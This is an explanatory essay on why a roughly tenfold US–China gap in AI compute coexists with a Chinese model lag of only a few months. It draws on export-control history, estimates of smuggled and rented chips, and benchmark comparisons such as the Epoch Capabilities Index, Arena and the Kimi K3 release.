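# Why a large US–China compute gap coexists with a small model-capability gap

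## What compute does in AI, and how DeepSeek raised the question

In AI, "compute" means processing capacity, either a stock of chips or the number of calculations a task uses. American companies have roughly ten times as much compute as their Chinese competitors, and much of the industry treats it as the main factor separating strong models from weak ones. Yet the best Chinese releases trail the best American ones by only months. This mismatch became a public question in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese company little known outside the field, released a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best.

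### What the chips do

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes how likely each possible next token is. The numbers that determine the function's behaviour are called parameters, or weights, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. Running the function mostly involves multiplying and adding. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

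Accelerators are chips that do huge numbers of these operations at the same time. Nvidia's H100, a standard model since 2023, has a theoretical peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that suits AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses that figure to convert counts of different chips into "H100-equivalents". A large model needs thousands of accelerators working on one job and constantly exchanging results, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as that of the chips themselves.

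Most of the work of making a model has traditionally gone into pretraining. The developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model, compares its predictions with the token that really came next, and adjusts the parameters a little each time. Engineers estimate the bill with a rule of thumb: about six FLOP per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for working out the correction. DeepSeek's V3 model makes a good example because the company gave the numbers in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it went through 14.8 trillion tokens:

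6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A single H100 running at its paper speed would need more than fifty years for that. DeepSeek had 2,048 H800s, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and finished in under two months. (At paper speed it would have taken about nine days. Real chips spend a lot of their time waiting for data.)

A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but is not much good at answering questions. Developers improve this through post-training. They first show the model examples of good answers, and then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely. Post-training V3 took only 5,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.66 million for pretraining.

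DeepSeek's next model, R1, relied much more heavily on reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company started from the pretrained V3 and gave it problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. The model wrote sixteen attempts at each problem and a program marked them, so nobody had to write out a solution for it to learn from. The method then adjusts each attempt's score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a right answer scores one and a wrong one zero, and four of the sixteen attempts are right, the right attempts get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The update then changes the model's parameters to make attempts like the right ones more likely and attempts like the wrong ones less likely.

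Over 10,400 such steps, the experimental version's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Without being told to, the model also began writing hundreds or thousands of tokens of working, including checks and new attempts, before giving an answer. This working was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so the researchers added thousands of readable examples and further rounds of training for the released R1.

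The last stage is inference, running the finished model to produce output. By the same rule of thumb, it takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token, or some 74 billion FLOP per token for V3 and R1. That is tiny compared with a training run, but it is needed for every token for every user, so longer answers take more compute. An answer with 10,000 tokens of working takes around twenty times as much as one of 500 tokens. Reasoning models, such as R1 and OpenAI's o1, are designed to use more inference compute on each question to get more questions right. Asking the same question many times and taking the most common answer uses still more compute, and it raised the experimental model's AIME score to 86.7%.

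Training a reasoning model also requires a lot of inference, because the model learns from answers it generates. At 512 attempts per step, the reinforcement learning run described above generated more than five million answers. A shortage of chips for running models therefore also makes it harder to improve them.

DeepSeek released V3 and R1 as open-weight models, which means anyone can download the weights and run the models on their own hardware. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models.

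### The export controls

The US government has tried since October 2022 to keep the best of these chips out of China. The first package, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), restricted sales of advanced AI chips, goods for supercomputers and the machines that make advanced chips. Officials cited weapons, military planning and surveillance. Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser had described a broader aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. Sullivan (2022) said the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most important chips. Barath Harithas argues in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* that the controls are really about AI, with semiconductors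 as the means. The government has since both tightened and loosened the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records a tightening in 2023, new limits on high-speed memory in 2024, and a decision in August 2025 to let Nvidia's weaker H20 chip be sold to China, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case sales of the stronger H200 to China, up to half the volume that American customers get. Six months later, a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Chinese companies could meanwhile rent abroad the chips they could not buy, a gap that a November 2026 rule is meant to close,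 according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the same rule requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion.

### DeepSeek's winter

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives the fullest account of the company's rise. By mid-2022, before the US export controls, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, then the best AI chip. Only four other Chinese companies, all big technology firms, had that many. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, set up DeepSeek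 in 2023 to pursue artificial general intelligence.

V3 came out in December 2024. In DeepSeek's own tests, it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The technical report put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding all earlier research. R1 followed on January 20, 2025. *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (Ball, 2025) points out that R1 was the first model to publicly match o1. DeepSeek reached that level before Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

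A week later DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Investors feared that the world would buy fewer chips if good models needed so few. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27. This erased $589 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history*. Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each lost more than a tenth of their value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*.

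The investors' reasoning soon proved wrong. According to CSIS, the rental price of H100s rose in the following weeks as customers rushed to run DeepSeek's models, and Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced spending plans nearly 50% above the previous year's record. Nvidia's shares recovered most of the loss. Researchers at American universities also soon reproduced some of DeepSeek's results, which some commentators had wrongly called Chinese propaganda.

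### Two lessons from one model

Policy analysts drew two opposite conclusions from the episode. One was that compute no longer mattered much, or mattered far less than everyone had assumed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) made a careful version of this argument within days. It argued that American companies had grown wasteful because they could always add more chips, while Chinese engineers could not and so found more efficient ways to train. The controls may therefore, it suggested, have sped up the progress they were supposed to slow. Brookings acknowledged that the argument depended on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate.

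Even if every number is right, this reasoning has a gap. V3 showed that 2,048 chips were enough to reach a certain level at the end of 2024, but not what the same methods would have produced on 50,000 chips. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) notes that the leading American companies also work constantly on efficiency, and CSIS adds that High-Flyer was obsessed with computing efficiency before any controls existed. Liang himself seemed to see scarcity as a hindrance. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said in July 2024, adding that the problem was the ban on advanced chips.

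The other conclusion was that compute still mattered and that the effect of the controls had yet to appear. Heim and Huang argued this in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, shortly after R1's release. Their argument rests on a mistake in the 2022 rules, which restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and link speed. Nvidia responded with the A800 and then the H800, which had slower links but were otherwise nearly unchanged. According to CSIS, officials had expected the rules to limit Chinese buyers to a chip from 2017. Instead, those buyers could legally order chips close to the state of the art until October 2023, when the government closed the loophole. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips bought that year. Data centres last for years, so Heim and Huang expected the real test to come when Chinese companies had to replace or expand theirs, and when a leading model might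 need 100,000 chips.

This explains DeepSeek convincingly, but its weakness as a forecast is that it gives no date. More than three years have passed since October 2023, American data centres have grown enormously, and the best Chinese models are still only months behind. Heim and Huang warned that smuggling and rented foreign chips would weaken the controls, so this evidence doesn't refute their view. But either the effects they predict need more time to appear, or other explanations are needed as well.

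### The puzzle

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reported that spring that the United States had roughly ten times China's compute, but that China would probably match American models within the year. Whether that is surprising depends on how large a lead a tenfold compute advantage should give. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates one to two years, or between half and all of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. By that estimate, a lag of a few months is too small. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that compute decides the race in the end, yet in its scenario China stays just three to six months behind through 2028.

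The two gaps also measure different things. The ratio of ten compares all the AI chips available to two countries' companies, whatever those chips are doing. The lag of months compares one American model with one Chinese model, out of those that their makers have chosen to release. So the puzzle is why a tenfold difference in the first goes with such a small difference in the second, and whether that will last. The main candidate explanations are these:

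- Returns to compute diminish, so ten times the operations give a better model but not a vastly better one.
- Most of a country's chips do other work than training its best model, and a Chinese company can still gather enough for one big run.
- Chinese developers have learned to get more capability out of each chip.
- Following is cheaper than leading, because a follower can copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models.
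- Companies differ in talent, data and judgement, and the one with the most chips does not always make the best model.
- The American advantage goes into serving more users and running more copies of a model, which a contest between single models does not measure.
- Chips take time to turn into models, so the present compute gap will show up in models that nobody has released yet.
- One or both gaps are mismeasured, since Chinese companies smuggle chips and rent them abroad, and American companies keep some of their best models private.

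## How large the compute gap is

There is no public register of AI chips, so analysts estimate the compute gap from company accounts, customs records, court cases and news reports. Their recent estimates of American compute range from 6 to 13 times China's, and much of that spread comes from differences in what they count.

A rack of Nvidia servers in Malaysia that belongs to a Singaporean cloud company and runs a Chinese developer's model counts as Malaysian by location, Singaporean by owner and Chinese by user. Counting by user matters most for what models a country can build, but it is also the hardest because cloud companies rarely disclose their customers.

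### Location, owner and user

In the most recent estimate, Pilz and Khan (2026) of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, project that the United States will contain 11 times as much compute as China at the end of 2026. The ratio drops to 8.1 to 1 when compute is counted by the user's home country instead of by location, because Chinese companies use a good deal of compute abroad. If the American total were the same in both counts, Chinese companies would be using about 36% more compute than China contains.

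Pilz and Khan also estimate that the top five American developers will average 1.37 million B300-equivalents each, against 130,000 for the top five Chinese developers. That is a ratio of about 10 to 1, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18. (A B300 does somewhat more than twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the Chinese average is around 300,000 H100-equivalents.) Pilz and Khan both want tighter export controls, but Parrack (2026), who argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States could safely slow down, uses a similar national ratio of 9 to 1. Parrack puts one leading American lab only about 3.5 times ahead of a Chinese counterpart, though, so the national ratio is a poor guide to the gap between any two particular companies.

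Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates how much AI compute each owner has. It estimates each major chip designer's total sales from revenue figures and industry analysts, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures and press reports. It converts the totals to H100-equivalents. For example, Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Each of the biggest American cloud companies owned more than that on its own. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, about 13 times as much as all Chinese companies combined.

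That overstates the gap in the compute each side can use. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips from smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon. Huawei is the only Chinese designer in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the data behind the estimate. The American figure usually includes a chip once its maker books the sale, which can be months before the chip is switched on. This delay probably inflates the American figure more than the Chinese one, because American companies have been buying faster. The 71% also includes chips that aren't used for frontier models. Google and Meta use some of theirs to choose adverts and recommend posts, and cloud companies rent theirs to many kinds of customers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, so a count by owner attributes their compute to Microsoft, Amazon and others.

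Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records as separate evidence and finds that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. That is a ratio of about 7 to 1 by location, well below the 11 to 1 that Pilz and Khan project. One possible reason is that Chinese customs records include some servers that left other countries illegally. The remaining 18% is in third countries, and much of the disagreement over who uses which chips concerns that share.

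*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, projects that in 2027 the United States will have 6 or 7 times as much compute installed as Chinese firms can access anywhere. It estimates that the ratio would rise to 12 to 1 if Washington stopped smuggling and foreign rental and withdrew its licences for H200 sales. About half the compute available to Chinese firms in 2027 would therefore come through those channels.

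Some published ratios compare only the compute each country buys in a single year, and these vary far more than ratios of all the compute each country has. In an earlier projection for 2026, the Institute for Progress calculated that the United States would acquire 31 times as much new compute as China if no American chips reached China. If the US government allowed sales of the B30A, a cut-down version of the B300, the ratio would be less than 4.

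In 2025, the figures usually cited were 75% of the world's AI computing power located in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of only 5 to 1. They came from Epoch AI's catalogue of individual computing clusters, compiled from public evidence and sorted by location. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) still uses the US figure, reporting that almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

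The catalogue covered only 10 to 20% of the world's cluster performance, according to the website *US vs China*. In March 2025 it contained 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China, a ratio of nearly 8 to 1, though the ratio varied even within this dataset. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owned about 5 million nine months later. Growth explains some of the difference, but the catalogue must also have missed most of the American stock. It missed Chinese clusters too, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds. The American count was probably the less complete of the two, in which case the catalogue understated the American lead. China's actual share has also shrunk since then.

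| Estimate | What it compares | Date | US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster catalogue | Known clusters, by location | 2025 | 5 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, ownership | Five largest US owners against all Chinese companies | End of 2025 | About 13 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, customs | Chips since 2022, by location | October 2026 | About 7 to 1 |
| Pilz and Khan | All chips, by location | End of 2026, projected | 11 to 1 |
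| Pilz and Khan | All chips, by user's home country | End of 2026, projected | 8.1 to 1 |
| Pilz and Khan | Average of the top five developers | End of 2026, projected | About 10 to 1 |
| Rhodium Group | Chips in the US against all compute available to Chinese firms | 2027, projected | 6 or 7 to 1 |

### Where China gets its compute

Based on Epoch AI's figures, China had legally imported or domestically produced about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. This includes Nvidia chips imported before October 2023, such as the H800s that DeepSeek used. After that date, the main legal import was the H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before Washington restricted them in April 2025. Because the H20 is slow at arithmetic, these purchases added only about 220,000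 H100-equivalents.

Legal imports have since nearly stopped. When the US allowed H20 sales again, China restricted imports of the chip to push companies towards domestic suppliers. The US now licenses H200 sales as well, but few of those chips had arrived by mid-2026.

Huawei has made up part of the shortfall. In 2025 it overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper. Some of its AI chips use processors made in Taiwan, on small pieces of silicon called dies. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced dies, is barred from making them for Huawei's AI chips, so a proxy company ordered them. CSIS reported in 2025, citing government sources, that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies this way before the scheme was discovered, enough for about a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use two dies each. Counting those chips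 as Chinese production overstates what China's own factories can make, and Huawei can't repeat the purchase. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's total output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power.

Smuggling is a much bigger source of compute for China than it was when the controls began. *Diversion and resale* estimates it from both ends of the trade. On the export side, indictments and press investigations allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, most of them in two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed much of it on to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Rhodium Group notes that the US government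 put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in November 2026. Few of these allegations have yet led to a verdict.

Epoch AI discounts the total for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gives 530,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch makes a second estimate by multiplying the number of dealers in China's grey market in 2024 (between 38 and 150) by the number of chips each sells in a year (from about 200 to 12,000). After an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers, this gives 700,000. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At 1.6 million, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

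The estimate's weak point is the detection rate. Epoch AI based its guess partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smugglers get caught as often. Two other groups reached similar figures. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. But ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

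Trade statistics provide a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference of roughly $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents. Since this is only one route, a total of several hundred thousand seems believable. Chinese procurement records give almost no sense of the scale. The nonprofit C4ADS (2026) found in them that universities and research institutes bought just 56 restricted Nvidia chips, for $1.7 million, in about half a year.

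The largest unknown is how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. Until November 2026 this was mostly legal, so there are few court cases to count. A May 2026 post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, sets an upper bound of about 9 million H100-equivalents, which is the compute left over after American labs have rented theirs. That is several times China's entire domestic stock, too loose a bound to be very informative. The lower bound of 670,000 fits press reports much better, and by the post's estimate the real figure is probably close to it. ChinaTalk's analysts estimated about 1 million, which would increase the compute available to Chinese companies by at least 80%.

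The new American rule may reduce the number of chips Chinese companies can rent. It requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule took effect on November 19, whereas Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay. Either way, it is too early to exclude rented chips from the count.

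At the end of 2025, Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were about a quarter of the world's stock, so the total was roughly 20 million, of which the five big American owners had about 14 million. Chinese companies owned a little over 1 million by Epoch AI's count, which puts the ratio between the two groups at about 13 to 1. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips raises the Chinese total to about 1.8 million and lowers the ratio to about 8 to 1. Including the low estimate of rented chips as well raises the total to about 2.5 million and lowers the ratio to a little under 6 to 1. With the highest estimate of smuggling, the ratio would be about 4 to 1.

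This estimate leaves out every American owner outside the five, so the true ratios were somewhat higher. They have probably risen since. The Carnegie Endowment expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, while China's legal imports have hardly recovered. "Roughly ten to one" is therefore a fair summary of the current gap, but it is not a measurement.

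### What rated FLOP leaves out

Almost all of these estimates measure a chip by its peak operations per second. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same method but warns that it can't capture everything. In practice, chips run far below their peak, as DeepSeek's did in training V3. The shortfall depends on the chip and the job, so it can change the ratio between the two countries.

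Memory is the main reason why rated FLOP can understate how useful a chip is. To generate a token, a chip must first fetch the model's active parameters from memory. V3 has 37 billion of these, which take up 37 billion bytes in an 8-bit format. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so fetching them takes 11 milliseconds. The 74 billion operations that follow take less than 0.04 milliseconds at peak speed. (V3 is too large for one chip, but spreading it over several speeds up both steps equally.) Serving many users together narrows the difference, because the chip can fetch the parameters once and use them for every user. Even so, memory speed often limits how fast the chip can generate tokens.

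Two chips with identical ratings can perform differently because the rating ignores memory. The Institute for Progress explains that the H100 and H200 contain the same processor die, but the H200 has more and better memory and is superior for inference. The H20 is a more extreme case. It has a small fraction of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory. Chinese buyers paid more than $80,000 per H100-equivalent for H20s, while the H100s in one smuggling case listed by Epoch AI were worth about $25,000 each at the manufacturer's price. The buyers had few legal alternatives, which must explain part of the premium, but they were also paying for the H20's memory. In 2025, RAND criticized Washington for taking months to act while chips suited to running models continued to reach China.

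Pilz and Khan find that the top five US developers have about 10 times as much compute as the top five Chinese developers, but only 6.2 times as much memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory. The memory bandwidth ratio may be the better measure of the gap in capacity to serve users.

Training a large model depends heavily on the links between chips, so the ratings of Chinese chips overstate how well they perform at it. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman) reports that the links between Chinese chips have less than half the bandwidth of NVLink, Nvidia's system, which leaves the chips waiting for each other more of the time. The software for Chinese chips is also less stable, and engineers lose time to crashes and to rewriting code that already works on Nvidia's chips.

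Chinese chips are also individually weaker. Feith, a supporter of export controls at the Hudson Institute, estimates that Nvidia's best chip is five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and notes that Huawei's new Ascend 950PR trails the H100 from 2022. Counting in H100-equivalents already accounts for this difference, because several weak chips count as one strong one. But it leaves out the extra electricity and links between chips that the weaker ones need to do the same work. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, built around Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world.

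Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90% of them on Western hardware. Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia, even though they have good reason to want a domestic alternative. Jensen Huang, as head of Nvidia, said that China was "right behind us" in AI computing, and Blablová and Rahman agree that Chinese hardware has been catching up on several measures.

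## How small the capability gap is

Most estimates from 2026 put the best released Chinese models between three and eight months behind the best American ones. For nearly all of these estimates, an analyst takes the best Chinese model and works out how long ago an American model was equally good. The estimates differ mostly because it is hard to decide when two models are equally good.

### Putting every model on one scale

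Epoch AI has the longest series of measurements. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines each model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions and tasks, into one score. The statistical method comes from educational testing and allows models to be compared even if they took different tests. Epoch jointly estimates how hard each benchmark is, how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and how capable each model is, choosing the values that best fit the observed results. GPT-5 scores 150 and the first version of GPT-4 scores about 126.

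For each day since 2023, Epoch AI measured how long ago an American model first outscored that day's best Chinese model by more than a point. Every model at the frontier was American. The Chinese lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, 14 months after GPT-4's release. When the series ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April.

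Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was four months behind the best closed one on average from January to May 2026. This gap is a close substitute for the US–China gap, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the frontier American ones are closed.

Four months is probably too low. In the same data, the gap averages 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. The four-month figure is lower because it relies on a lenient test of catching up. Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher outright, which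 is closer to what most people mean by catching up, the lag was six months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a simpler version of the same statistics, in which a model's chance of solving a task depends only on its ability minus the task's difficulty. In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

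CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it has a stake in the results. But it committed to its benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. Its later result was also more favorable to China. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about as good as GPT-5.2 from December, a lag of six months.

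### What a 2.7% lead means

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that in March the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, led the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0, by 2.7%. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) described the gap as largely closed.

The scores come from Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like the Elo ratings of chess players. Opus had 1,503 points, and a 2.7% lead puts Dola-Seed at about 1,464. If *d* is the difference between two ratings, the stronger model should win this share of the votes:

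1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With a difference of 39 points, visitors would prefer the American answer to the Chinese one only 56% of the time.

The percentage means very little because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's rating without changing any prediction, but the lead would shrink to 1.6%. Caixin Global also gives the figure for February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4%, or about six points, which corresponds to o1 winning 51% of the votes between them. On this measure, the American lead was larger in March 2026 than a year earlier, so these figures don't support the claim that the gap is closing.

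Even the 56% is a poor measure of the gap between the models on difficult work. Many of the prompts people type into a chat website are easy enough for both models, so the vote depends on style. CAISI's scale uses the same 400-point convention but is based on whether a model solved the task. On that scale, the same Opus 4.6 scored 199 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means about three times the odds of success. The comparison is loose because V4 is a different Chinese model, but that probably doesn't explain a fivefold difference between the two point gaps.

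### Kimi K3

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by July 27. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model, nearly twice the size of DeepSeek V4. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that analysts had not expected a Chinese model this strong until early 2027.

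In its first results, K3 scored 57 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averages nine evaluations of economically useful tasks. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with 59, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 60, scored higher. Sol was then a week old and Fable five weeks old. K3 also ranked first on Arena for front-end code, which produces the part of a website that users see, with 1,679 points to Fable's 1,631. By the formula above, people would prefer K3's work to Fable's 57% of the time.

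Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied mainly on Arena for the claim in its title. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But Moonshot acknowledged in its announcement that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

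Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, thought K3 had cut China's lag from a disputed six to nine months to "say 3-5 months". He saw K3 as evidence that Chinese companies could do more than follow quickly, and thought everyone should now give a higher probability to China taking the lead outright, even if that wasn't the most likely outcome.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Kimi K3*, put the lag at no less than four months, with six as his best guess. He noted that K3's preliminary ECI score fell exactly on the line through earlier Chinese models. K3 was also much bigger than its predecessors, which by itself should make a model better, and Moonshot would not be able to make such a jump in size again soon. He counted ten Chinese or related releases between R1 and K3 that had prompted, or could have prompted, another round of claims that America's lead was gone.

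The estimates overlap at four to five months, so the disagreement is mostly about whether K3 broke the trend. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), has the most detailed calculation and estimates K3's ECI at 155.5 from the first benchmark results, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That score falls between GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5, which implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. When scaling01 instead fitted a line through each country's frontier models, the lag was 6.1 months, and the Chinese line never caught up with the American one.

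The same exercise on Artificial Analysis' index gave a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months for K3, compared with 2.9 months between the fitted curves, and projected that China would overtake the US in late 2027. K3 was therefore ahead of the Chinese trend on this index, but scaling01 thought that only later Chinese releases would show whether it was a real break from the trend or an outlier.

### Why the estimates disagree

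In the same week, the same person estimated K3's gap at one and a half months and at five months, so the choice of index matters a lot. Chinese models are strong at agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools, and at short programming problems. Together these make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI has no such fixed weights, and hard mathematics, where K3 did badly, counts for more in it. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, K3 got about 39% right while some American models came close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness, which seems fair. A company choosing a model for office work may care more about that index than about the ECI.

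Developers choose their benchmarks too. Moonshot published 35 results for K3, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cybersecurity, very long inputs or serious mathematics. Moonshot also ran every test at maximum effort, which uses more inference compute than many customers will want to pay for.

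Developers can also tune a model to the public tests, because they know what these look like. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's results put it eight months behind. The two mostly agreed on public benchmarks. In CAISI's tests, V4 scored 90% to Opus 4.6's 91% on graduate-level science questions, and beat it by 97% to 92% on one set of competition mathematics. V4 fell well behind on tests that its developers could not have seen in full. It scored 46% against 63% on the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and 44% against 60% on PortBench, which has models rewrite software in another programming language.

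Tuning is one explanation for this pattern, but some of it would appear anyway. When every good model scores above 90% on a test, the test can't show much difference between them, and the private tests happened to be harder. K3 also did very well on at least one private test. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that it came second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a set of unpublished, realistic office tasks, with 1,543 points to 1,574. K3's predecessor had scored 727 points lower. K3 couldn't have achieved this by memorizing public questions, though it took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

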